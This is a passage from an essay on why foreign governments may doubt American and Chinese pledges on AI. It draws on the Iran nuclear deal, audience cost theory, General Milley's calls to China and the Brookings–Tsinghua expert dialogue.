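Foreign governments sometimes look to American domestic politics when judging an American promise, and this can make them trust the promise less. In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement, left it in 2018. When the Biden administration tried to revive it, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later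 president would leave again, and American officials answered that they could not bind their successors.

Iran had paid attention to American voters, but its concern was that they might elect a president who didn't want to keep the promise. Chinese officials have similar reasons to doubt American pledges on AI after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. They may care more about whether the opposition supports a pledge than about whether voters would punish a president who broke it.

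Domestic trouble can also alarm a rival. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence indicated that China feared an American attack. Chinese officials reportedly suspected that Trump might start a crisis to help him win re-election. Milley called again in January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Mao had reasoned in much the same way if he really did think that Nehru was picking a fight to distract his public. A president whose support was collapsing might therefore seem to Beijing more likely to break an AI promise, even though, according to audience cost theory, that is when breaking it would do her the most political harm.

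Milley gave his assurances in private, so no voter could have punished him or Trump for breaking them. He had little to offer except his word and a working relationship with Li.

The American and Chinese governments have publicly judged each other on AI mainly by conduct. After their first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the White House said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. Neither suggested that the other's leader would face trouble at home for breaking a promise. But diplomats seldom say such things in public, and the most important assessments are secret.

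American officials have still seen value in a public Chinese promise. That same month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, and invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. China made one with the United States in Lima six months later. The statement might restrain Chinese officers, or embarrass Beijing abroad if China broke it, even though Dean can hardly have expected Chinese voters to enforce it.

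American and Chinese experts talk about AI more regularly than their governments do. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), describes twelve rounds of dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since October 2019. The Americans who take part could explain to officials how Chinese AI policy is changing and who in China might object if its leaders broke a pledge. But Li writes that they work largely apart from the policy experts who brief congressional committees on AI, so what they learn may not reach the people judging China's promises.

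Trust between the experts is limited as well. Some of the Chinese institutions involved have direct government ties, and Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. If a leading Chinese scientist praised Xi's promise to keep humans in control of AI, an American could not easily tell whether the scientist would criticise Xi for abandoning it.

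The Brookings and Tsinghua group has also produced a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. If officials in each country knew what the other side meant by a term such as "human control", they would be more likely to recognise the same conduct as a breach. A leader would also find it harder to claim afterwards that her rival had misunderstood her, although the glossary cannot make either government keep a promise.
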